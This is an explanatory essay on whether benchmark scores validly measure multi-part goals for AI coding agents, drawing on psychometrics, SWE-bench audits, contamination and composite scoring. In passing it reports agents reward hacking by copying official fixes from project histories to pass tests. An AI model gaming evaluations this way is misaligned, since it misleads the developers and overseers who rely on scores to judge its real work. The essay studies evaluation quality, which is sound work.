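# The Validity of Benchmarks for AI Systems with Multi-Part Objectives

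## Objectives, indicators and what a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers, customers and governments rely on benchmark scores when they decide which systems to release, buy or regulate. Most goals for an AI system have several parts, but a benchmark usually measures only some of them. Whether its score supports a claim about the whole goal is a question of validity, which psychologists studied for intelligence and personality tests decades before AI researchers did.

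Suppose the maintainers of a program (the people who decide which changes go into its code) give a fault report to an AI agent, which here means a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little human help. They will accept the agent's change only if it meets five requirements. The change must work, meaning that it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else. It must include new tests that would detect the fault if it returned. It must also be documented, follow the project's style and be maintainable, so that a programmer who has never seen it could understand and alter it a year later. The benchmark only runs a set of unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one, and records a pass if every test succeeds.

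### From an objective to a number

The maintainers have a multi-part objective, a goal with several requirements that a system can meet or miss separately. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for all or part of an objective, such as the share of unit tests that a change passes. No indicator in the evaluation measures the agent's own tests, the documentation, the style or the maintainability, so these are omitted parts of the objective. Unit tests do not fully cover even the requirement that the change work, because they check only the behaviour that the test writers thought to check.

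*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. The task is what the system has to do, and the metric is the rule that turns its output into a number. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. In the software example, the task is to repair the fault and the metric is pass or fail on the unit tests, but the phenomenon is harder to name. The benchmark's designer might call it "fixing software issues" or "software engineering", and the choice matters because the second name implies a much broader ability.

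Evaluators sometimes measure several things and merge them into a composite score, usually a weighted average. Suppose they add a style checker and a count of documented functions to the unit tests, with weights of 0.6 for the tests and 0.2 for each of the others. An agent with 0.70 on tests, 0.90 on style and 0.50 on documentation gets 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.70. The composite covers more of the objective than the tests alone, but maintainability still has a weight of zero because nobody has measured it.

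A scheme from Wallach and colleagues (2025), summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), helps to locate where parts of a goal are lost. It separates a background concept (here, the loose idea of a good fix), a systematised concept (the list of five requirements), a measurement instrument (the unit tests) and the resulting measurements (the passes and fails). A designer can leave something off the list, such as security, which the maintainers forgot to mention, and can lose more when building the instrument. Someone who goes straight from "good fix" to unit tests, without first writing a list, has no way to notice either loss.

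### The chain from a score to a decision

Readers use a benchmark score to infer an agent's capability, and from that capability they infer whether the agent will be useful in real work and whether it will be safe to use. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe these three inferences and collect cases in which each one fails. The cases come from published research and from agents' logs, which record step by step what an agent received, did and produced.

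If an agent passes on 60 of 100 issues, we might infer that it can repair about 60% of faults of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues call the soundness of this inference from score to capability internal validity. The estimate is too high if the agent found the later official repair in the project's version history and copied it, as evaluators have caught real agents doing. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the intended objective. The estimate can also be too low if a tool is missing from the test environment or the scoring program contains a bug. Kirgis and colleagues cite one such bug in HCAST, a suite of agent tasks, which led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

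Even if the agent really can repair 60% of the faults, it may not be useful to the maintainers, which is a question of external validity. If the code is unreadable, they must rewrite or reject it, and one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite found that maintainers would not merge half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of this type. The score can also understate an agent's usefulness. On hard issues, an agent may complete most of a repair, which the metric records as a failure even though a programmer might gladly finish it by hand.

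Showing that an agent is safe to use requires separate evidence, because a capable agent can do harm on the way to a correct result. Failed runs can also receive the same score despite doing very different amounts of harm. For example, an agent that leaves a syntax error in its change and an agent that deletes an entire branch of the project's code both score zero on the issue they were meant to fix.

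The inferences to usefulness and to safe use both start from capability, so a false estimate of capability undermines both, but good evidence of usefulness does not support the inference to safe use. Michael Kane, a theorist of test validity, developed a similar scheme with finer steps for educational testing. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Generalisation is the step from performance on these 100 issues to performance on test issues of the same sort. It is easy to overlook when reading a leaderboard, but a different hundred issues might have given a score of 52.

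### Construct validity and the evidence for it

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. The construct is an attribute that no one can observe directly, such as anxiety in a person or reasoning ability in a language model. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They were concerned with attributes for which psychologists had no accepted standard, so no single comparison could settle whether a test worked. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, give the example of speed at sudoku, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Showing that it is poor takes several kinds of evidence.

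Content evidence concerns whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only a subset that is easy to measure (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). If the construct is acceptable work, the software benchmark covers it poorly, since four of the five requirements are missing. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, called this fault construct underrepresentation in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He called the opposite fault, in which something foreign to the construct affects the scores, construct-irrelevant variance. An example is an agent that fixes the bug but fails because it saved its answer in the wrong file format. Messick thought that both faults occur in all assessments, which seems right for benchmarks, so finding one of them is not by itself a reason to discard a benchmark.

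Convergent evidence is agreement between a test and other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. If the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the ambition explanation looks weak.

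Correlations of this kind can also put rough bounds on how valid a test is, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that two measures have in common. In another example from the same paper, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, but according to the theory, creativity is independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, 0.60² = 36% gives a tentative lower bound. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variance, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

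In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent application of these two kinds of evidence to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and checked how closely the model rankings agreed within and between groups. Rankings from safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning or knowledge often agreed as strongly across concepts as within one. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

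These results do not show which benchmarks are at fault. Two safety benchmarks may disagree because one of them is bad or because their designers meant different things by the same word, and Desai and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Strong agreement is also ambiguous. If a new maintainability benchmark ranks fifty agents exactly as the unit tests do, somebody would have to read the code to find out whether agents that pass more tests also write more maintainable code or the new benchmark is just measuring test-passing again.

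Predictive evidence compares a score with a later outcome. For the software agent, one could record its pass rate today and then count how many of its changes the maintainers accept over the next six months. For many purposes this is the most direct check available, but it inherits the faults of the outcome, since maintainers in a hurry sometimes accept bad code. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about psychiatrists' ratings, which may be no better a measure of a trait than the test being examined.

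*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) defines ecological validity as the extent to which benchmark tasks reflect real-world tasks. A benchmark of genuine fault reports from working projects is more ecologically valid than one of invented puzzles, but it falls short of actual work if every report is complete and the agent never has to ask the maintainers what they meant. Even when the tasks are realistic, the scoring may not be, as when the metric ignores the documentation.

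Another check is to change the test-taker and test again. Cronbach and Meehl borrow an argument about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork and test score, the higher score supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves the score but not the schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of that construct.

### Why validity belongs to an interpretation

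Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask simply whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People may draw several kinds of inference from the same benchmark score, and evidence for one kind does not establish the rest. Messick likewise treated validity as a property of what scores mean. Scores depend on the items, the test taker and the setting, so evidence from one setting may not carry over to another. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which an evaluator writes out the claims to be based on a score, lists the inferences and assumptions that lead to them, and evaluates those, with more ambitious claims needing more support.

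Suppose that agent A's changes pass the unit tests on 60 of 100 issues and agent B's pass on 50. Claiming that A repairs more of these faults requires little more than honest runs and enough issues to rule out luck. If the maintainers would accept half of each agent's passing changes, A has 30 acceptable changes and B has 25. The benchmark still ranks the agents correctly for acceptable work, but anyone who reads A's 60% as the share of issues with an acceptable change overestimates that share by a factor of two.

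The ranking can also be wrong. If A writes sprawling code, so that maintainers accept only 40% of its passing changes against 60% of B's, the totals are 24 for A and 30 for B, and the order reverses. Using pass rates to rank agents on acceptable work therefore assumes that they do not differ enough on the omitted parts to outweigh the gap in test results. Benchmark reports seldom state that assumption, and a pass rate cannot confirm it.

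Theorists still disagree about what "validity" should cover. Messick's definition includes both the interpretation of a score and the actions that people base on it. Cizek (2016) argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that these are incompatible concerns and that combining them has held back both theory and practice. The dispute has limited consequences for readers of benchmarks, because even Kane, who counts uses among the things to validate, holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use built on it, and that rejecting a use need not overturn the interpretation. On either view, a maintainer who accepts that A repairs more faults than B still needs separate evidence before letting A change the code without review.

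### Observing, selecting and training

People use indicators to observe, select and train AI systems. A laboratory observes a system when it runs unit tests on an agent and publishes the pass rate. A developer selects among systems when it tests twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest score. In training, the developer adjusts the model so that behaviour which raised the pass rate becomes more frequent. Selection and training both exert optimisation pressure, a push towards higher values of the indicator. Selection does not change the versions, but it favours those whose scores overstate how good they are. The more versions the developer tries, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest partly through luck or a quirk of the tests.

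Training changes a system's behaviour in whatever way raises the indicator, whether or not the omitted parts of the objective also improve. Evidence that the score tracked the objective before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards, just as coaching can raise a pupil's test marks without improving their schoolwork.

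## How choosing indicators leaves out parts of the goal

Choosing an indicator can leave out parts of the objective long before anyone trains a system on it. The broadest evidence on how designers choose indicators comes from a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract, and used a language model to narrow those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522, excluded 77, and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the rest, such as how the designers defined what they were measuring, where the tasks came from and how they scored the answers.

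Many of the questions call for judgement, so pairs of reviewers independently answered them for a random 46 papers. On average they agreed 68.1% of the time. Two people who answered at random would also agree now and then, and Bean and colleagues correct for this with a kappa statistic:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of answers on which the pair agreed and k is the number of possible answers. Random answering gives κ = 0 and perfect agreement gives κ = 1. The average κ was 0.524, which is moderate. But the pairs agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question, so κ = 2 × 0.537 − 1 = 0.07, barely better than random answering. The review's percentages are therefore rough, and a few are very rough.

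### What goes missing at each step

Designers begin by defining a phenomenon, and in 61.2% of the benchmarks they described it as a composite of separate abilities (the reviewers agreed on this question 58.5% of the time). Most useful goals are composites, so this is not a flaw in itself. Designers who named the parts usually scored them separately; the reviewers recorded 261 cases where they did and 46 where they did not. A part that designers name therefore has a fair chance of receiving its own score. The bigger losses come from parts that designers leave unnamed or rule out of scope. The reviewers counted 253 benchmarks where designers aimed to measure only a subset of what their own definition covered, and 196 where they aimed to measure all of it.

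The next step is to find tasks. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English, while 40.7% included artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each character believes. These are the least reliable figures in the review, because pairs of reviewers agreed only 31.7% of the time on how realistic the tasks were.

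Designers also have to sample from all the tasks they could have used. In doing so, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

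In the software example, the metric also restricts which tasks can be included. A benchmark scored by unit tests can include an issue only if some test fails before the repair and passes after it. A request to reorganise confusing code without changing its behaviour has no such test. The benchmark therefore leaves maintainability out of the scoring and also excludes the tasks that depend on it most.

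The choice of metric can also leave out parts of the goal. Designers used exact matching for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and used nothing else in 40.7%. They included human ratings in 13.0%. Exact matching suits arithmetic, where only one answer is right, but it doesn't measure how the model reached that answer. A model that recalls the answer to a word problem gets the same score as one that works it out, which matters a good deal if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning.

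The claim is the last link in the chain. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, but the reviewers found just 18 cases in which the claims went beyond the designers' own definition, so designers seem to seldom overclaim by their own standards. The problem starts when readers see a benchmark called a test of "reasoning" or "software engineering" on a leaderboard and assume a broader definition than the designers used.

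### Omitted parts and foreign requirements

All the losses described so far are cases of what Messick called construct underrepresentation. They tend to inflate a system's score, since poor work on the missing parts doesn't lower it. Construct-irrelevant variance, the effect on scores of something outside the construct, often lowers the scores of good work, although it can also raise a system's score, as when the system has already seen the answers.

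A benchmark that requires a particular output format also tests whether a model can produce that format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured format, such as JSON (a strict notation for exchanging data between programs), which models can struggle to produce. Suppose two models each know the answer to 80% of the questions, but one produces valid JSON 99% of the time and the other 85% of the time. If formatting errors are unrelated to which questions a model can answer, their scores are 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 79% and 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. The eleven-point gap comes entirely from formatting, but a reader would take it for a difference in knowledge.

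Whether the format is part of the goal depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that wants a model to feed data to its billing software needs valid JSON, so the eleven points reflect something it wants to measure. If the company wants to know how much chemistry the model has learned, the eleven points are measurement error.

Evaluators can separate formatting skill from the skill they want to measure by testing formatting alone, allowing retries, or checking that the program extracts answers accurately. The same approach works for other side skills, such as arithmetic. GSM8K's designers gave their model a calculator because they realised that arithmetic slips could hide sound reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have built this separation into the benchmark itself, for instance by letting models answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate.

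Reducing the effect of irrelevant factors on a benchmark's scores can make the benchmark leave out more of the goal. Multiple-choice questions, for example, remove most formatting problems, but people rarely use a model by giving it four answers to choose from.

### Why cheap indicators win

I suspect that designers keep using unit tests, even when they know the tests miss most of what maintainers want, mostly because of how the costs are distributed.

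Once a developer has paid for a test suite, running it on another model costs almost nothing, whereas human judges must be paid for every answer from every model. A developer comparing 20 versions of an agent on 500 issues has 10,000 code changes to judge. At fifteen minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours of an engineer's time, well over a working year, and the next 20 versions will take as long again.

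Metrics that take little effort to run are also easier to defend. Exact matching gives the same mark to the same answer every time, while expert reviewers disagree, as Bean's own reviewers did. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out parts of the construct it is meant to measure.

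Research on AI agents often uses indicators that leave out parts of the goal. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025. Technical measures, such as task success and speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety and governance measures in 53%. Human-centred measures, such as trust and usability, appeared in 30%, as did economic measures. Only 15% of the papers combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% tracked any measure over time.

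Jafari Meimandi and colleagues attribute this imbalance to a bias towards metrics that are easy to automate, replicate and put on a leaderboard. That is plausible, but their counts are better evidence of the imbalance than of its cause. A researcher presenting a new planning method, for example, may leave out user trust because the method has no users yet.

### Tests that reject correct work

Unit tests can also fail good changes. The best-documented cases come from two OpenAI audits of benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. Each problem gives a model a description of a change to a software project and a copy of the code from before the original developers made it. Hidden tests then check that the model's change produces the behavior the tests require and that the rest of the program still works.

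SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems from Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and discarding those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, despite the earlier screening.

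In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that were missing from the description. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. Such tests partly measure how well a model guesses, which is a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance.

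OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, while five engineers separately reviewed each one. The percentages from the two audits are easy to confuse because they refer to different samples.

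| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks under close review | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for review | o3 failed to solve them consistently | Automated filter flagged them |
| Faulty tasks | About 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

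OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public set is broken. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is at least 16.4%, which suggests that Verified is the sounder benchmark. The 59.4% reported for Verified covers only the audited problems, so comparing it with Pro's 30% would wrongly make Pro look sounder. The 16.4% is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 problems in Verified. The model o3 solved those problems reliably, so their tests probably do not reject correct work very often, but some may be too lenient.

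In the audit of Pro, the engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Weak tests are another case of underrepresentation, this time within the one requirement that unit tests are supposed to cover. The gap between the two figures suggests that automated reviewers are worse at noticing what a test fails to check than at noticing an unfair demand.

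OpenAI has an interest in these results, since both benchmarks rank its products against its competitors'. But it was criticising a benchmark it had built and withdrawing its own recommendation. Its standard for a good test is also narrow, requiring only that the test fully verify that the code works correctly. A benchmark that met this standard would still omit documentation, style and maintainability, and maintainers reject working code over these.

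### When models have seen the answers

Unfair tests become more misleading when a model's training data contains the problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one problem, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate Django version that introduced it.

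To see how far this issue extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini recited a repair from Django when given only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked questions, OpenAI used a further model to check that it had not revealed too much.

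This is good evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the material. It is weaker evidence of how much that exposure raised their scores, because OpenAI does not report how many problems each model could reproduce from memory. As a rough indication of scale, the 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the set, and the best published score had risen by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit.

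The two faults also compound each other. If passing a test requires a name that can't be guessed, a model that remembers the name can pass where a capable programmer would fail, so on those problems the benchmark comes close to measuring memory alone. Something similar may be happening on SWE-bench Pro. The engineers' figure of 34.1% faulty tasks includes 9.4% whose main fault is leniency. In the other 24.7%, a correct solution might well fail, and a model that failed them all could score at most about 75%. The best models pass 80.3%. Either many of these faults are less of an obstacle than they look, or the models have information that the task description does not contain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the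 projects' histories.

### When one indicator can stand for the rest

Defenders of narrow indicators can answer much of this criticism by arguing that the parts of a goal may improve together. If agents that pass more tests also write clearer code and better documentation, because all three depend on general skill, then ranking agents by pass rate will also rank them correctly on the qualities nobody measured. Paying engineers to grade readability would then add very little information.

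Psychologists express this idea with a latent factor model, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies to AI:

x = Lf + e

For each AI model, x is the list of observed scores and f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, called factors, that nobody can observe directly. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The term e is the part of the scores that the factors do not explain, such as effects specific to one test or measurement error.

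Suppose that one factor, coding skill, lies behind an agent's test results and the readability of its code, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8:

tests = 0.9f + e₁

readability = 0.8f + e₂

If every quantity except the error terms has a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to skill and to each other, the correlation between test results and readability is the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Test results then account for 0.72² = 52% of the variance in readability, which makes them a useful stand-in. If documentation has a loading of only 0.3, its correlation with test results is 0.27, and they account for only 7% of its variance. The defence can therefore hold for some omitted parts but not others.

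Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The scores tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.64 between two groups of tasks, although single pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the scores shared. Two earlier studies that he reviews, with 29 and 591 models, found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

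He argues that this dominant factor mostly reflects a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. Larger models do better at nearly everything. Once he controlled for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. His own factor model lets size influence the abilities and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It replaces the dominant factor with three sizeable ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced nearly the same split, so the curve may have done more than size to break up the dominant factor.

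The defence holds almost equally well whether ability or model size makes the scores move together, but the cause matters to a buyer choosing between models of similar size. Controlling for size lowers the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and the shared variance from about 41% to about 23%, so one score predicts another much less well.

A factor model can only relate scores that somebody has collected, and all of Kearns's come from multiple-choice puzzles. These scores don't show whether a model that tracks shuffled objects well also writes good documentation or behaves safely. A single factor may also combine different abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, points out that a method that assigns each model one latent ability cannot detect whether that ability mixes several separable constructs.

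Predicting stronger models from weaker ones is harder still. Kearns set aside one group of tasks at a time, fitted three prediction methods to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and used them to predict the top 20%. All three did worse on the top scores. The average squared error of his method rose from 0.86 to 1.16, and that of a method based on size alone rose from 1.70 to 3.56. Some loss of accuracy is normal on new data, but developers most want to rely on a cheap indicator at the top of the range. His method had a lower average error than the next-best method, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

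The defence is weakest when a developer trains a model on the indicator. Kearns says that his analysis is observational and does not support causal claims. He also doubts that released models form a stable population to generalise from, because companies may publish only those that do well in internal tests and the models change quickly. Correlations across past models describe how scores varied when models differed in size, design and training data, but they do not show what happens when a developer trains a model to raise one score.

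The equations for tests and readability show why. Training can raise the test score by improving coding skill, f, or by increasing e₁, the part of the score that is specific to the tests. Suppose the score rises by one standard deviation. If the whole gain comes from skill, f rose by 1/0.9 = 1.11 standard deviations, and readability improves by 0.8 × 1.11 = 0.89 standard deviations. If it comes from e₁, readability does not improve. The correlation of 0.72 between test scores and readability among earlier models is compatible with either outcome.

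Even without cheating, e₁ can grow. Bean and colleagues observe that when many researchers work to improve results on one popular benchmark, they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. Memorization has the same effect, since a model that has memorized Django's edit_only parameter passes one more problem without writing code that is any easier to read.

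## How combining several scores into one hides failures

Combining scores can hide failures even when an evaluation measures every part of the objective. Suppose the maintainers now require that a change works, is readable and has documentation, and they check all three on every change. System A meets each of the first two requirements 95% of the time but documents its changes only 40% of the time. System B meets each requirement 75% of the time. Which system ranks higher depends on the rule for combining the scores.

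### Averages, joint success and the worst part

Compensatory scoring takes a weighted average, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. If sᵢ is the share of cases in which a system meets requirement i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the score is

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

With equal weights, A scores 76.7% and B scores 75%.

Conjunctive scoring gives credit for a case only if the output meets every requirement. For each case, let xᵢ be 1 if the output meets requirement i and 0 if it does not. The score J is the average over all cases of the product

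x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ

If success on each requirement is independent of success on the others, J equals the product of the separate rates. A then produces a fully acceptable change 36% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40), and B 42% of the time (0.75³).

Worst-part scoring reports only the lowest rate, min(s₁, …, sₖ), which is 40% for A and 75% for B.

The right scoring rule depends on what happens when a system misses a requirement. If the maintainers can repair each miss in an hour, the average ranks the systems correctly. Over 100 changes, A misses 5 + 5 + 60 = 70 requirements and B misses 75, so using A saves the maintainers five hours. If they reject any change that misses a requirement, they need the conjunctive score. Worst-part scoring suits requirements such as not leaking passwords, where a low pass rate would rule a system out regardless of its other merits.

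One rule that falls between these is the geometric mean, the kth root of the product of the k rates, which gives 71% for A and 75% for B. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who compare countries, uses it to show how an average can hide low scores. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same average as one that scores 6 on all four, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

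Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all these averages into one formula:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₖᵖ) / k]^(1/p)

The generalized mean, M(p), combines the scores for each part into one number. It equals the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest score. In published ratings across ten cognitive domains, GPT-5 averaged 58% despite scoring zero for storing long-term memories. Its geometric mean was 16%, and averaging M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 gave 24%.

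The drop from 58% to 16% shows a severe gap that the average hid, but the exact figure of 16% means little because it depends on what replaces the zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. If he had used a thousandth, the result would have been about 31%. Worst-part scoring avoids that choice but, as he points out, the score changes only when the weakest part improves. GPT-5 could have got much better or worse at everything else and still scored zero.

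### Why the parts need scoring on the same cases

The figures of 36% and 42% for joint success assume independence, which separate pass rates cannot confirm. Out of 100 changes from B, 25 fail each requirement. If the same 25 changes fail all three, the other 75 are fully acceptable. If no change fails more than one, 75 changes have a fault and only 25 are acceptable. In general,

max(0, s₁ + … + sₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(s₁, …, sₖ)

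A's joint rate is between 30% and 40%, and B's is between 25% and 75%, so B's could be nearly twice A's or lower than A's.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 76.7% | 75% | A |
| Geometric mean | 71% | 75% | B |
| Worst part | 40% | 75% | B |
| All three, if independent | 36% | 42% | B |
| All three, possible range | 30–40% | 25–75% | Unknown |

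The more requirements there are, the harder it is to infer from the individual pass rates how often a system meets all of them. A system that meets each of five requirements 90% of the time may meet all five in 50% to 90% of cases. With ten requirements, the range is 0% to 90%. Hard issues probably cause several failures at once, which would make the rate of meeting all requirements higher than if failures were independent. But an agent with a limited number of steps may write either good tests or good documentation and seldom both, which would make the rate lower.

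To measure how often a system succeeds on every part of a task, evaluators have to score all the parts on the same cases and keep the results for each case. They can't calculate this from a unit-test score on one benchmark and a readability score on another, however accurate both are. The correlations Kearns reported between benchmarks also don't help, because they don't show whether one model's failures fall on the same cases.

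### What the weights mean

The weights in a weighted average determine how much of a gain on one part makes up for a loss on another. The composite in the first section gave 0.6 to unit tests and 0.2 to documentation, so one extra point on tests made up for three lost points on documentation. People usually choose weights to reflect how important each part is, but the OECD handbook warns that weights in arithmetic and geometric averages do not express this. Maintainers who say that documentation is a fifth of what matters to them have not agreed to accept undocumented code in return for a few more passing tests.

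Small changes in weights can reverse a ranking. If documentation has weight w and the other two requirements share the rest equally, A scores 95 − 55w and B always scores 75. A leads under equal weighting, where w is 33.3%, but B leads once w exceeds 36.4%.

The handbook shows the same effect in the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators. With equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries. With weights based on pairwise judgements of importance, it ranks second, and the Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh. Finland ranks first under all five methods the handbook compares, so some conclusions hold even when the weights change.

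Equal weights are a value judgement too, as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. Averaging test questions uniformly treats each one as equally valuable. They tried a different standard, based on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with, and found that questions in a common set of benchmarks rarely drew on those activities. They accept that workers' wishes are only part of social welfare, since they leave out consumers and safety, for example. (They also derive the best weights for a designer who expects developers to respond to the benchmark.)

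The effective weights can also differ from the stated ones. If agents' documentation scores range from 10% to 90% and their test scores only from 70% to 75%, documentation decides nearly the whole ranking even at equal weights. Counting something twice also raises its effective weight. If an evaluator adds a second documentation measure on which A and B each score the same as on the first, the equal-weight averages become 67.5% for A and 75% for B, and B moves ahead of A although neither system has changed.

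### Rankings that depend on the other tasks

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much this kind of reweighting can change real leaderboards. They considered replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so when scores are averaged, it works like lowering the task's weight. They then searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most.

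On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the search reversed the order of 54% of all model pairs. On SuperGLUE, where model rankings are much more similar across tasks, it reversed 12%. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the share of reversed pairs had a 0.96 correlation with diversity, meaning how much the rankings differ between tasks.

Some such trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranks the models identically, no choice of weights can change the result, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. A benchmark for a multi-part objective is useful because its parts can disagree, and when they do, the weights can change the ranking. The strength of the relationship is less certain, because the comparison includes two artificial benchmarks, one random and one that repeats a single task, which lie at the extremes by construction. The search was also for the worst case,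 and could reduce a task to as little as 1% of its real answers.

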